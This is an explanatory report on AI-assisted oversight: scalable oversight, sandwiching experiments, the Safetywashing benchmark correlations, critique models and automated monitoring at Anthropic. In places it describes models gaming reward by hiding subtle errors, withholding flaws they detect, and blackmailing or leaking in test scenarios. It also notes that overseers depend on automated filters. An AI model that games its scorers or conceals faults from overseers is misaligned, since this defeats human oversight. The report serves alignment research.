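# Which AI Skills Strengthen Human Oversight and Alignment Research, and Whether They Can Be Advanced Separately

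## Why some AI skills might help people supervise AI

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means people checking what an AI system does and correcting it. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Both require judgements, such as whether an answer is true or whether the case for releasing a new system is sound. These judgements get harder as AI systems take on work that their overseers could not do themselves. Some researchers therefore hope that AI systems can help people make them, for instance by pointing out errors in another model's work that a person would have missed.

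AI skills that help people supervise AI are rarely useful only for that. A model that can find a flaw in a safety argument can probably also find a flaw in a plan for training a more powerful model. This is why there is interest in skills that would help overseers a good deal while adding less to general research ability, meaning a model's skill at producing new results in any field, including AI research itself. It is not obvious that any such skills exist.

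### How developers train and score a language model

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Developers collect a very large body of text and run the model over it. At each position, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that comes next, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, −log *p*, averaged over all the text. The penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. After trillions of predictions, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, which requires a fair amount of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning. People choose the text, but nobody grades the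 model's output at this stage, because the next token in the text is the right answer.

After this stage, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers usually train it next on example conversations, again by prediction, and then use reinforcement learning, where the model writes several answers to a task and a scorer gives each one a number. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make answers with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely, and the process repeats with the slightly altered model.

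The scores may come from people, who see two answers and pick the better one. Because people are far too slow to rate millions of answers, developers fit a second model, called a reward model, to the raters' choices. It gives each answer a number *r*, usually fitted so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A's number is 1 higher than B's, the predicted probability is about 73%. The reward model then scores answers in place of the raters.

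Scores can also come from a program, such as a set of tests for code or an answer key for mathematics, or from another language model that grades answers against written criteria. These scores still depend on human judgement, because people wrote the tests or criteria and decided that the grading model was good enough. Human judgement is also involved after training, when people and automated monitors check the finished model's behaviour and decide whether to release, restrict or retrain it.

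### When the judges cannot tell good work from bad

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Suppose a reviewer catches every glaring error but only one subtle error in ten. If a generator (the model producing the work) replaces its glaring errors with subtle ones, its score will rise even though it is wrong just as often. This can happen without any intention to deceive. Automated scoring has the same weakness, because a program can pass every test by handling only the cases the tests cover.

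This problem gets worse as the gap in ability between the system and its overseer widens. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans for handling severe risks, gives the example of a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, the company's program for the board game Go. Go is an easier case than AI safety because a bad move eventually shows up in a lost game, whereas a wrong claim that a new AI system is safe might be discovered only after an accident.

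They propose a remedy they call amplified oversight, which other researchers call "scalable oversight". The goal is to score each output as well as a person would who understood all the system's reasons for it and had unlimited time to reflect. To get closer to that, they suggest training two copies of a model to point out flaws in each other's output to a human judge. If one copy slips in a subtle flaw, the other should find and explain it, so the judge can mark the first copy down.

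As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, this relies on the hypothesis that questions too hard for people to judge directly can be broken down into questions they can judge. They add that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, in which case developers would have to model the bias and correct for it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), doubts that the approach can be extended indefinitely. He finds it hard to see how any such technique would let average workers from an online task marketplace assess new research in string theory. His example is extreme, and the overseers of AI research would be experts, but it is still unclear how much expertise a human judge needs before an AI assistant's help is useful.

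### Differential technological development

Improving some AI skills ahead of others is an example of a more general strategy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), named it differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. He argued that bans are weak because somebody will probably build any technology that promises large profits, and with something like a self-replicating nanomachine a single breach could be fatal. People can still influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. In biotechnology, the strategy would mean speeding up vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons. According to the entry on *Differential progress* at the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site,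 Bostrom offered the idea as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. He also classed developments that advance offence and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes them, and the same test applies to AI skills that help overseers and AI developers equally. The principle alone does not determine which technologies to speed up. In the same paper, Bostrom favoured getting superintelligence early because he thought its dangers would have to be faced at some point anyway and it would reduce other risks.

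### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes the ordering problem for AI as a contest between two feedback loops. In the AI capabilities feedback loop, AI systems write code, run experiments and find efficiencies that make the next systems more capable, and those systems then do more of the same work, faster. In the AI safety feedback loop, safe access to capable AI systems improves people's ability to handle still more capable ones. AI labour can go into alignment research, evaluating how dangerous a system is, and the coordination and governance that would let developers hold back when they need to. He compares the most powerful system a developer has built with the most powerful system the developer knows how to make safe. The aim is to keep the first below the second at every stage, by raising the second fast enough or by restraining the first.

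The speed of safety work relative to capabilities work matters more here than the total amount done. Suppose a developer's safety methods would work for systems a year of progress beyond its current best. If safety and capabilities advance at the same pace, that margin lasts. If AI labour doubles the pace of capabilities work while safety work continues at its old pace, the margin is gone after twelve months. Carlsmith worries about a case like this, in which AI labour drives capabilities while safety work stays limited by people, who are slow and scarce.

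There are reasons to expect AI to speed up capabilities research more easily than alignment research. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in the thread *can we safely automate alignment research*, argues that capabilities gains can be checked against revenue, and later against the output of chips and electricity, whereas alignment rests on human judgement that may be faulty. Developers can also try again after a failed capabilities experiment, but they may not be able to after an alignment failure. The commenter concludes that capabilities research may just be easier to automate, and that no amount of effort would rule this out. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that many alignment research tasks are hard to supervise, so AI agents doing them could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments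 even without sabotaging the work.

Poor evaluation also slows the automation of capabilities research and of commercially valuable science, so companies have their own reasons to fix it. Carlsmith finds this only slightly reassuring, because the fixes could arrive after AI systems have already sped up capabilities work a great deal.

### How much AI development AI systems already do

AI systems already do some of the work of building more capable AI. Most of the public figures concern one company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. That share is measured in lines of code, and people still chose most of the goals.

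In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how far Claude has automated the company's research and development. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work entirely without human involvement in any area the company measured. The ratings deserve some caution because Claude models produced them. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude model assign the automation levels (凤凰网, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026).

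An outside estimate followed in November 2026 from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, after Anthropic gave it access to internal data and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace and says that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and the public version lacks most of the evidence METR thought most useful because Anthropic removed it. If safety work did not speed up at all, the one-year margin in the example would be used up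 in 40 months at 1.3 times the earlier pace and in six months at 3 times.

Supervision at the same company already runs largely through AI systems. Raj reports that around 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. Automated monitoring flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of these reached a person. Human reviewers therefore depend almost entirely on the automated filter to pick the right ones. Anthropic also describes human review of code as a new bottleneck, now that Claude writes code faster than people can read it.

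Much of the labour behind these numbers could serve either capabilities or safety research, since an agent that writes experiment code for a capabilities team can also write it for a safety team. Raj reports that in one sampled week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. The company cautions that safety research often needs less computing power than training frontier models, so the share understates the effort by some unknown amount. Even so, a general rise in AI research ability will mostly help the work that already gets most of the developers' resources, which is the reason to look at particular skills.

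### The candidate skills

Seven skills recur in proposals for AI-assisted oversight:

- Critique is a statement of what is wrong with a piece of work, specific enough for a person to check, and a model that writes good ones can direct a reviewer to the faulty line.
- Verification is judging whether a piece of work is correct, and for mathematical proofs and computer programs a model can sometimes produce evidence that a simple, trusted program then checks mechanically.
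- Honest and calibrated reporting means that a model states what it internally holds to be true, with a confidence that matches how often it is right.
- Explanation gives a person the grounds for an answer in a form that the person can follow and test, though a fluent explanation can also sell a wrong answer.
- Readable reasoning concerns the chain of thought, the text that a model writes as it works towards an answer, from which an observer may be able to predict what the model will do.
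- Help with interpretability, the study of what a model's internal numbers represent and compute, would let AI systems do part of the slow work of examining other AI systems from the inside.
- Carrying out alignment research is the broadest of the seven, and an AI agent that proposes, runs and evaluates alignment experiments is often called an automated alignment researcher.

Shah and colleagues think several of these support one another. For example, interpretability could test whether a model's explanation reflects the reasoning that produced its answer. In April 2025, they judged the field too young to have done this.

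The case for advancing a skill on the list ahead of the rest requires that the skill help overseers, that developers can improve it separately, and that some further premises hold about timing and who would use the skills. The oversight gain is how much better a person judges AI work with the AI's help than without it. Measuring this gain requires a comparison with real judges, because a model may score well alone while people ignore its good criticism or accept its bad criticism. Separability is the extent to which a skill can improve without an equal rise in general research ability, and measuring it means tracking both through the same training. One reason to doubt separability is that a model that reliably spots bad work can also serve as the scorer in reinforcement learning, and so help train a better generator.

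## How to measure whether a skill helps oversight more than it helps research

To measure how much a skill helps oversight, researchers need the right answers to questions that the people in the experiment cannot reliably answer themselves. They also need to know how good the model would have been at research without the improvement in the skill, so that they can measure whether the skill can be advanced separately from research ability.

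### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, proposed an experimental design called sandwiching, in which experts supply the right answers. The name refers to the model's ability at the chosen task, which lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable results with the model's help, and the experts take no part until the end, when they mark the work.

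*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) works out the proposal in detail and illustrates it with an example about medical advice, taken from Cotra. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, along with much outdated and mistaken material. People without medical training try to get only sound advice from it, without asking a doctor or reading the literature, and clinicians then check how well they did. The non-experts are in the position everybody would be in if AI systems knew more than any expert, except that clinicians can still catch their mistakes.

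In this design, the oversight gain is the non-experts' accuracy with the model's help minus their accuracy without it, where accuracy means agreement with the experts' answers.

Bowman and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tried a simplified version on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long, and the researchers allowed five minutes per question so that nobody could read a whole story. For each set, five paid participants answered 100 questions with a chat assistant, then 100 different ones without it. Published answer keys replaced the experts.

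| Percentage of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The gain was 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY, a little over half the gap between the participants and the experts. Participants using the model also beat the model alone by about ten points, so they were doing more than copying its answers. In their notes, they describe asking for single facts before a conclusion, and restarting the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself.

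The experiment probably overstates somewhat how much the assistant helps. Bowman and colleagues dropped one participant from each group because they had scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model. Keeping them would have broken the conditions of sandwiching, but dropping them removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which real overseers would not. The assistant raised participants' confidence more than their accuracy. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. Even when the participants' combined vote was as certain as the scale allowed, 19% of the MMLU answers were wrong.

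Answering questions, as these participants did, also differs from an overseer's usual task, which is to judge work that a model has already produced. A closer test for AI research would be to give reviewers experiment reports with known flaws and count how many they find with and without an assistant.

### Judges who believe whatever the model says

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Their objection also applies to oversight gain. Suppose a judge who gets 60% of questions right alone starts accepting every answer the model gives. If the model is right 90% of the time, the judge's accuracy rises to 90%, an oversight gain of 30 points, although no oversight has taken place. If a later model were wrong half the time, the same judge's accuracy would drop to 50%, and the judge would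 have no way to notice.

One proposed measure is the agent score difference. In one run, a model argues for the true answer, and the judge gives that answer a probability *p*_true. In a separate run, the model argues for the false answer, and the judge gives that answer a probability *p*_false. The score is log *p*_true − log *p*_false, the advantage the model gets from arguing for the truth. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, it is about 0.29. If the judge believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the score is zero, which seems right for such a judge.

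Sudhir and colleagues tested their measure on only 100 grade-school mathematics questions, with a language model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge. Debate, in which two models argue opposite sides, did better than the other arrangements. Letting the judge question a single model did worse than giving the judge no arguments at all. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show how a human judge would do. The measure also assumes, as they acknowledge, that a model told to argue for a falsehood behaves like one whose own goal is to deceive.

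Oversight gain remains useful for comparing skills because it measures what overseers get right. But a test of it should include many cases in which the assistant is wrong or argues for the wrong side, with results for those cases reported separately. The test should also count false alarms, since a reviewer can catch every flaw by objecting to every report.

### Setting the gain against the research it brings

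Suppose reviewers using a model catch 50 of every 100 flaws in research reports, and a developer can choose between two training steps. (The numbers are invented.) Step A raises the number of flaws caught to 70 and increases the model's research output by 5%. Step B raises the number caught to 75 and increases research output by 40%.

On oversight gain alone, step B wins by five points. Step A, however, brings four extra flaws caught for each extra percent of research output, and step B brings about 0.6. The difference shows up in the number of flaws that get through. If flaws grow in proportion to the amount of research, and reviewers manage to look at all of it, the count goes like this:

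| | Flaws caught per 100 | Research output | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| After step A | 70 | 105 | 31.5 |
| After step B | 75 | 140 | 35 |

Step B produces better reviewers than step A but lets more errors past them. The two steps would have let the same number of errors through if step B had raised research output by 26%. If each step sped up capabilities work by the same percentage as it raised research output, and did not speed up safety work, step B would use up a one-year safety margin in 30 months and step A in 20 years.

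The ratio of oversight gain to extra research output can also mislead. A training step that raised the catch from 50 to 51 and left research output unchanged would have an infinite ratio but be nearly worthless, so the size of the oversight gain matters too. Some of the extra research output might also go into safety. And the example assumes that a model's research output can be measured, which nobody knows how to do well because it depends on the people, computers and projects around the model. In practice, researchers use benchmarks instead, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule.

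### Two senses of separability

Researchers use the idea of separability in two senses, and the difference is easy to miss.

To measure separability across models, researchers score many existing models on a skill and on general ability, then check whether the models that are good at one are good at the other. This takes little compute because it requires no training. To measure separability under training, they study what happens when a developer deliberately improves one skill in one model. This requires at least two versions of the model that are identical except for that training.

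A skill can fail the correlation test but pass the training test. Imagine five models of increasing size that score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a test of research ability and catch 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 flaws out of 100. The correlation is perfect, so the skill does not look separable. But suppose a developer trains the middle model on thousands of flawed reports, after which it catches 70 flaws instead of 50 and its research score rises from 30 to 31. By the training test, the skill is almost entirely separable. The scores were correlated because larger models were better at both.

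Two skills can also look unrelated across models even though training one improves the other. Suppose some developers have trained their models to be polite about users' work, so that several of the strongest models rarely mention flaws. Flaw-finding and research ability would then look unrelated across models. But if a developer trained one of those strong models to point out flaws, it might also start checking its own plans more carefully, and its research might improve as much as its reviewing.

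The case for advancing a skill early, or for training some reasoning skills and not others, depends mainly on whether the skills are separable under training, because developers decide what to train. Most of the published evidence, though, is about whether skills are separable across models.

### The *Safetywashing* study

The best-known study of this kind, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. For example, a developer might train a larger model, see its score on a truthfulness benchmark go up, and advertise the model as safer, when any larger model would have scored higher.

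They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering logic puzzles, everyday physical reasoning, medical exam questions, school and competition mathematics, and general knowledge, including MMLU. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescaled each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 so that hard and easy benchmarks counted equally.

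Next they reduced each row to a single number. Principal component analysis gives each benchmark a weight, choosing the weights that make the models' weighted sums vary the most. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise the sums could grow without limit. This set of weights is the first principal component, and a model's weighted sum is its capabilities score. If all 12 weights were equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. The actual scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct. The score accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the table, so models that were good at one benchmark tended to be good at the others.

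Finally, Ren and colleagues compared the capabilities score with each safety benchmark, reversing the safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They used Spearman's correlation, which depends only on rankings. If *d* is the difference between a model's places in two rankings of *n* models, and there are no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)). For example, if two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two, Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. The correlation ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. They report it as a percentage, so 81.2% means a correlation of 0.812.

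| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long stories | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoidance of harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Refusal to echo the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

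For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything under 40% as low. By that standard, the four benchmarks with positive figures are hard to distinguish from additional capability tests. On sycophancy, more capable models did worse. About half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated closely with capability.

Their results also cast doubt on attempts to guess which skills will be separable. HaluEval, one of their benchmarks, tests something close to an oversight skill, because a model has to judge whether another model's text contains invented facts. For chat models, the correlation with capability was 89.1% for dialogues, 34.2% for summaries and 18.4% for answers to questions. Nobody would have expected that spread from the description of the skill, though some of it may be noise.

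### The choice of metric

The clearest case in the study is calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Ren and colleagues measured it in two standard ways and reached opposite conclusions.

In its simplest form, the Brier score is the average squared difference between each answer's stated confidence and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error groups answers by stated confidence. It is the square root of the average squared difference between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were right, with each group weighted by its number of answers. Lower is better for both.

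Consider three invented models, each of which states the same confidence for every answer:

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 90% | 0.09 | 0 |
| Q | 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0 |
| R | 90% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Models P and Q are both perfectly calibrated, so the gap between their Brier scores comes entirely from accuracy. Model P's score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, and model Q's is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Model R is overconfident, yet its Brier score is much better than model Q's.

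This is because the Brier score is the sum of the squared RMS calibration error and a refinement term. The refinement term is the average of *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of answers that are right at a given level of confidence. It shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. For model R, the squared calibration error is 0.01 and the refinement term is 0.09.

Across the chat models, accuracy on MMLU (used here instead of the capabilities score) had a correlation of 95.5% with the Brier score and 20.1% with RMS calibration error. The correlations for image-recognition models were similar, at 98.5% and 15.2%. Calibration would therefore seem inseparable from general ability if measured with the Brier score, but separable if measured with RMS calibration error.

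Ren and colleagues recommend RMS calibration error for this reason, and they are right when the goal is to compare the calibration of different models. But it can miss improvements that help an overseer. A reviewer with time to check only 10 of 100 answers can't use model Q's confidence to choose them, because it is the same for every answer. Another model, also 60% accurate and perfectly calibrated, might state 100% confidence on the 20 answers it always gets right and 50% on the rest. That model is far more useful to the reviewer, and its Brier score is better, at 0.20 instead of 0.24, but the RMS calibration error is zero for both models.

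The same thing happens when models act as judges. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents' actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. Its main metric is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a judge that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models they tested.

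The separability figures also changed with the metric. A model's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with its MMLU score. For specificity, the share of safe records it correctly passed, the correlation was only 0.16. Specificity therefore makes this oversight skill look separable, but a judge that never raises an alarm would score perfectly on it.

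### What the correlations leave open

Ren and colleagues mainly asked which safety problems will shrink as models grow, so that safety researchers can work on the others. A correlation across models of different sizes is reasonable evidence on that question, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a developer trains one skill. Their largest model, Falcon 180B, has 360 times as many weights as their smallest, and size improves nearly everything. The safety scores in their study followed the amount of computing power spent on training about as closely as they followed capability, with a correlation of 83.1% for TruthfulQA and 91.6% for QuALITY. We would expect this pattern if computing power drives both safety scores and capability, whether or not anyone could train the skill separately.

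QuALITY also illustrates the difference between a question-answering score and an oversight gain. Bowman and colleagues used its questions to measure how much a model helps people who have no time to read the story. Ren and colleagues gave the questions to models alone and found that more capable models answer more of them. The 88.8% figure supports their complaint that developers should not present a higher QuALITY score as progress on scalable oversight, but we can't tell from it whether the oversight gain rises with capability at the same rate, or at all. A weaker model that always quoted the relevant passage might help reviewers more than a very capable one that explained itself badly.

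The capabilities score is only a rough stand-in for general research ability. All 12 benchmarks have known answers, and none requires a model to choose a problem or run an experiment.

A strongly negative correlation also needs careful interpretation. Ren and colleagues found correlations between −81% and −88% on WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons on which they counted ignorance as safe. They reasonably class the test as resistant to safetywashing, since building a more capable model does not raise the score. But the score follows capability about as closely as QuALITY does, in the opposite direction. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the underlying reason, which is that evaluators may judge GPT-5 worse than GPT-2 simply because GPT-2 could not have helped design a weapon.

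The models are also old. Ren and colleagues published the study at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, and tested open models such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5. Eight of the 26 chat models were different sizes of Qwen 1.5. The researchers advise developers to recheck the correlations as training methods change, and the individual percentages are best read as describing the models of that time.

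### Newer evidence

No one seems to have published a rerun of their full method on models from 2025 or 2026. Wang and colleagues come closest. They tested up to 22 models, released in 2024 and 2025, on four agent-safety benchmarks, and used MMLU and GPQA together to measure general knowledge. Knowledge correlated at 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse in those scenarios. When they expanded the group to 40 models, the second correlation shrank to −0.16, though the uncertainty was wide enough that −0.44 and −0.16 may not really differ.

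They also report that an apparent trade-off in their own results disappeared when they tested more models. With seven models, recognising safe records on R-Judge and refusing harmful tasks on another benchmark had a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, it was 0.02. A quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Correlations from a handful of models are therefore almost no evidence that skills are separable. The 26 models in the 2024 study are a sounder basis, but they came from only eight developers.

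Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 agent safety benchmarks and found early signs in several that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. This fits the negative correlations for sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI, but it is also based on comparisons between existing models.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) is the most informative recent case on whether training can advance skills separately. It compares two models trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power. One received OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. The other received the same data with 5% replaced by conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. Any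 difference between the models therefore comes from that 5%, apart from chance variation between training runs.

The second model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour, by 9.1 points on average over all 53. It was also more capable, scoring 76.2% against 71.5% on GPQA and 30.5% against 23.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering. Its gains in competition mathematics and instruction-following were smaller or noisier and could have been chance. Jagadeesh and colleagues report these numbers as reassurance that the training does not reduce capability. But they are a warning for anyone hoping to advance good behaviour ahead of capability, because the two rose together.

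The two senses of separability also gave different results in this study. Across OpenAI's existing models, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only about 0.11, so a model's score on one test barely predicted its score on another. Yet training on a single bundle of traits improved scores on most of the tests at once. When the researchers limited the new conversations to health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. A follow-up experiment suggests that the reward was responsible. A model trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness showed no significant improvement on any of the 10 tests compared.

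The study tests the model's own behaviour, so it does not measure whether the model improves oversight. To measure this for a skill such as critique, researchers could still compare two models with equal computing power, but add a sandwiching experiment in which reviewers look for known flaws with the help of each model in turn.

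## Finding faults compared with producing work

Researchers have already run experiments roughly like this on critique, in which human reviewers looked for known flaws with and without a model's help. A critique names a fault specifically enough for a person to check it. A verdict is only a judgement that the work is right or wrong, and a corrected answer replaces the work without identifying the fault.

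Suppose a model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629. A verdict would be that the sum is wrong, and a corrected answer would be 1,405,629. To check either, a person has to redo the addition. A critique would be that the sixth digit from the right should be 4, which a person can check by adding one column and any carry into it. The difference matters much more for a long program or a safety assessment, where redoing the work might take weeks.

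### Critiques of summaries

The addition example comes from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, a 2022 OpenAI study by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues. Their main task was to write an answer, no longer than a paragraph, to a question about a passage. They paid people to write answers, verdicts, critiques and corrected answers, and trained language models to imitate them. One passage was a story about a quiet king called Steve. A summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

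In the central experiment, people listed every fault they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques by the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Those with the model's critiques listed about 50% more faults. To check whether they were just accepting bad suggestions, the researchers had also asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. Reviewers found the recorded flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it, each with a margin of error of about 5 points. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' critiques valid and 73% of the others', so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest.

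Assistance improved oversight by 18 points, but the assisted reviewers still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The task was also fairly easy, taking people at most about ten minutes, and Saunders and colleagues warn that the result might not carry over to harder tasks. Their approach assumes that judging a critique is easier than judging the original work, which they note may not be true for a plan to solve climate change. Checking such a plan may depend on complex economic questions, which may depend on predictions about the climate.

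### Flaws a model detects but does not state

A model may rate an answer as probably flawed but fail to explain what is wrong with it. To find out how often this happens, Saunders and colleagues compared models' abilities to generate answers, judge them (which they call discrimination) and critique them. They put these abilities on a common scale by measuring the quality of the answer a developer would get by using each one to choose an answer.

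| Ability | How the procedure chooses an answer |
|---|---|
| Generating | The model writes one answer. |
| Judging | The model writes two answers and keeps the one it rates less likely to be flawed. |
| Critiquing | The model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person judges the critiques, and the answer with the less serious valid fault wins. |

One way to score each procedure is by how often people prefer its chosen answer to a single answer from the same model, counting ties as half. Generating scores 50% by definition. The other two procedures can score at most 75% when choosing between two answers, because a perfect judge would pick that same answer half the time, which is a tie, and a better one the other half. With *N* answers, the maximum is 1 − 1/(2*N*).

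Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model scores 50% at generating, 58% at critiquing and 65% at judging. The gap between generating and critiquing is then 8 points, and the gap between generating and judging is 15. The 7-point gap between critiquing and judging is the worrying one for oversight, because it means that the model's verdicts reflect something about the answers that its critiques do not convey to a person.

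For summaries, Saunders and colleagues found that judging beat critiquing by about the same margin at every model size, as larger models got better at both. On artificial tasks with known answers, judging beat critiquing on logic puzzles, but critiquing beat judging on addition and reading comprehension. They suspect critiquing can do better because a person checks the critiques, so the model can offer a doubtful one without penalty if the person rejects it, whereas its verdicts don't get this check.

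The gap matters most when critiques guide training. Suppose raters reward answers when neither they nor the critic can find a valid fault. Reinforcement learning will then favour answers with flaws that the critic fails to state, and the raters will be confident in bad work. If the model instead stated every flaw that affected its judgements, raters could mark those answers down. Saunders and colleagues speculate that this could be a substantial step towards solving the technical part of alignment.

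A model trained directly on verdicts, without critiques, learns from human labels, which reflect only what people noticed. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security hole that nobody has discovered yet. No label would mark code as insecure because of it, so the model would probably not object to it. A model that writes critiques might describe the hole, and a person could then confirm that it was there.

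The gap does not prove that a model has found a particular fault and left it out, because a verdict can rest on statistical cues, such as a writing style that the model associates with careless workers. Saunders and colleagues also note that their approach cannot expose a problem that a model cannot put into words, and they think this may be a core difficulty of alignment.

### CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied critiques of computer code instead of summaries. They used reinforcement learning to train a GPT-4 model, CriticGPT, to review answers from ChatGPT.

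People who rate critiques may not notice what a critique has missed. The researchers therefore paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. They asked the programmers to make sure that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The programmers then rated several critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they knew about the inserted bugs. A reward model learned to predict their ratings and supplied the scores for training.

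Programmers from the same pool also reviewed code without help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. They caught far fewer inserted bugs than CriticGPT did, mostly because they wrote shorter reviews. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to theirs more than 80% of the time. The advantage seems to have been smaller for bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself, but accounts differ on what was compared. The paper's abstract says that raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of these cases, while OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives 63% as the preference for CriticGPT's critiques over ChatGPT's.

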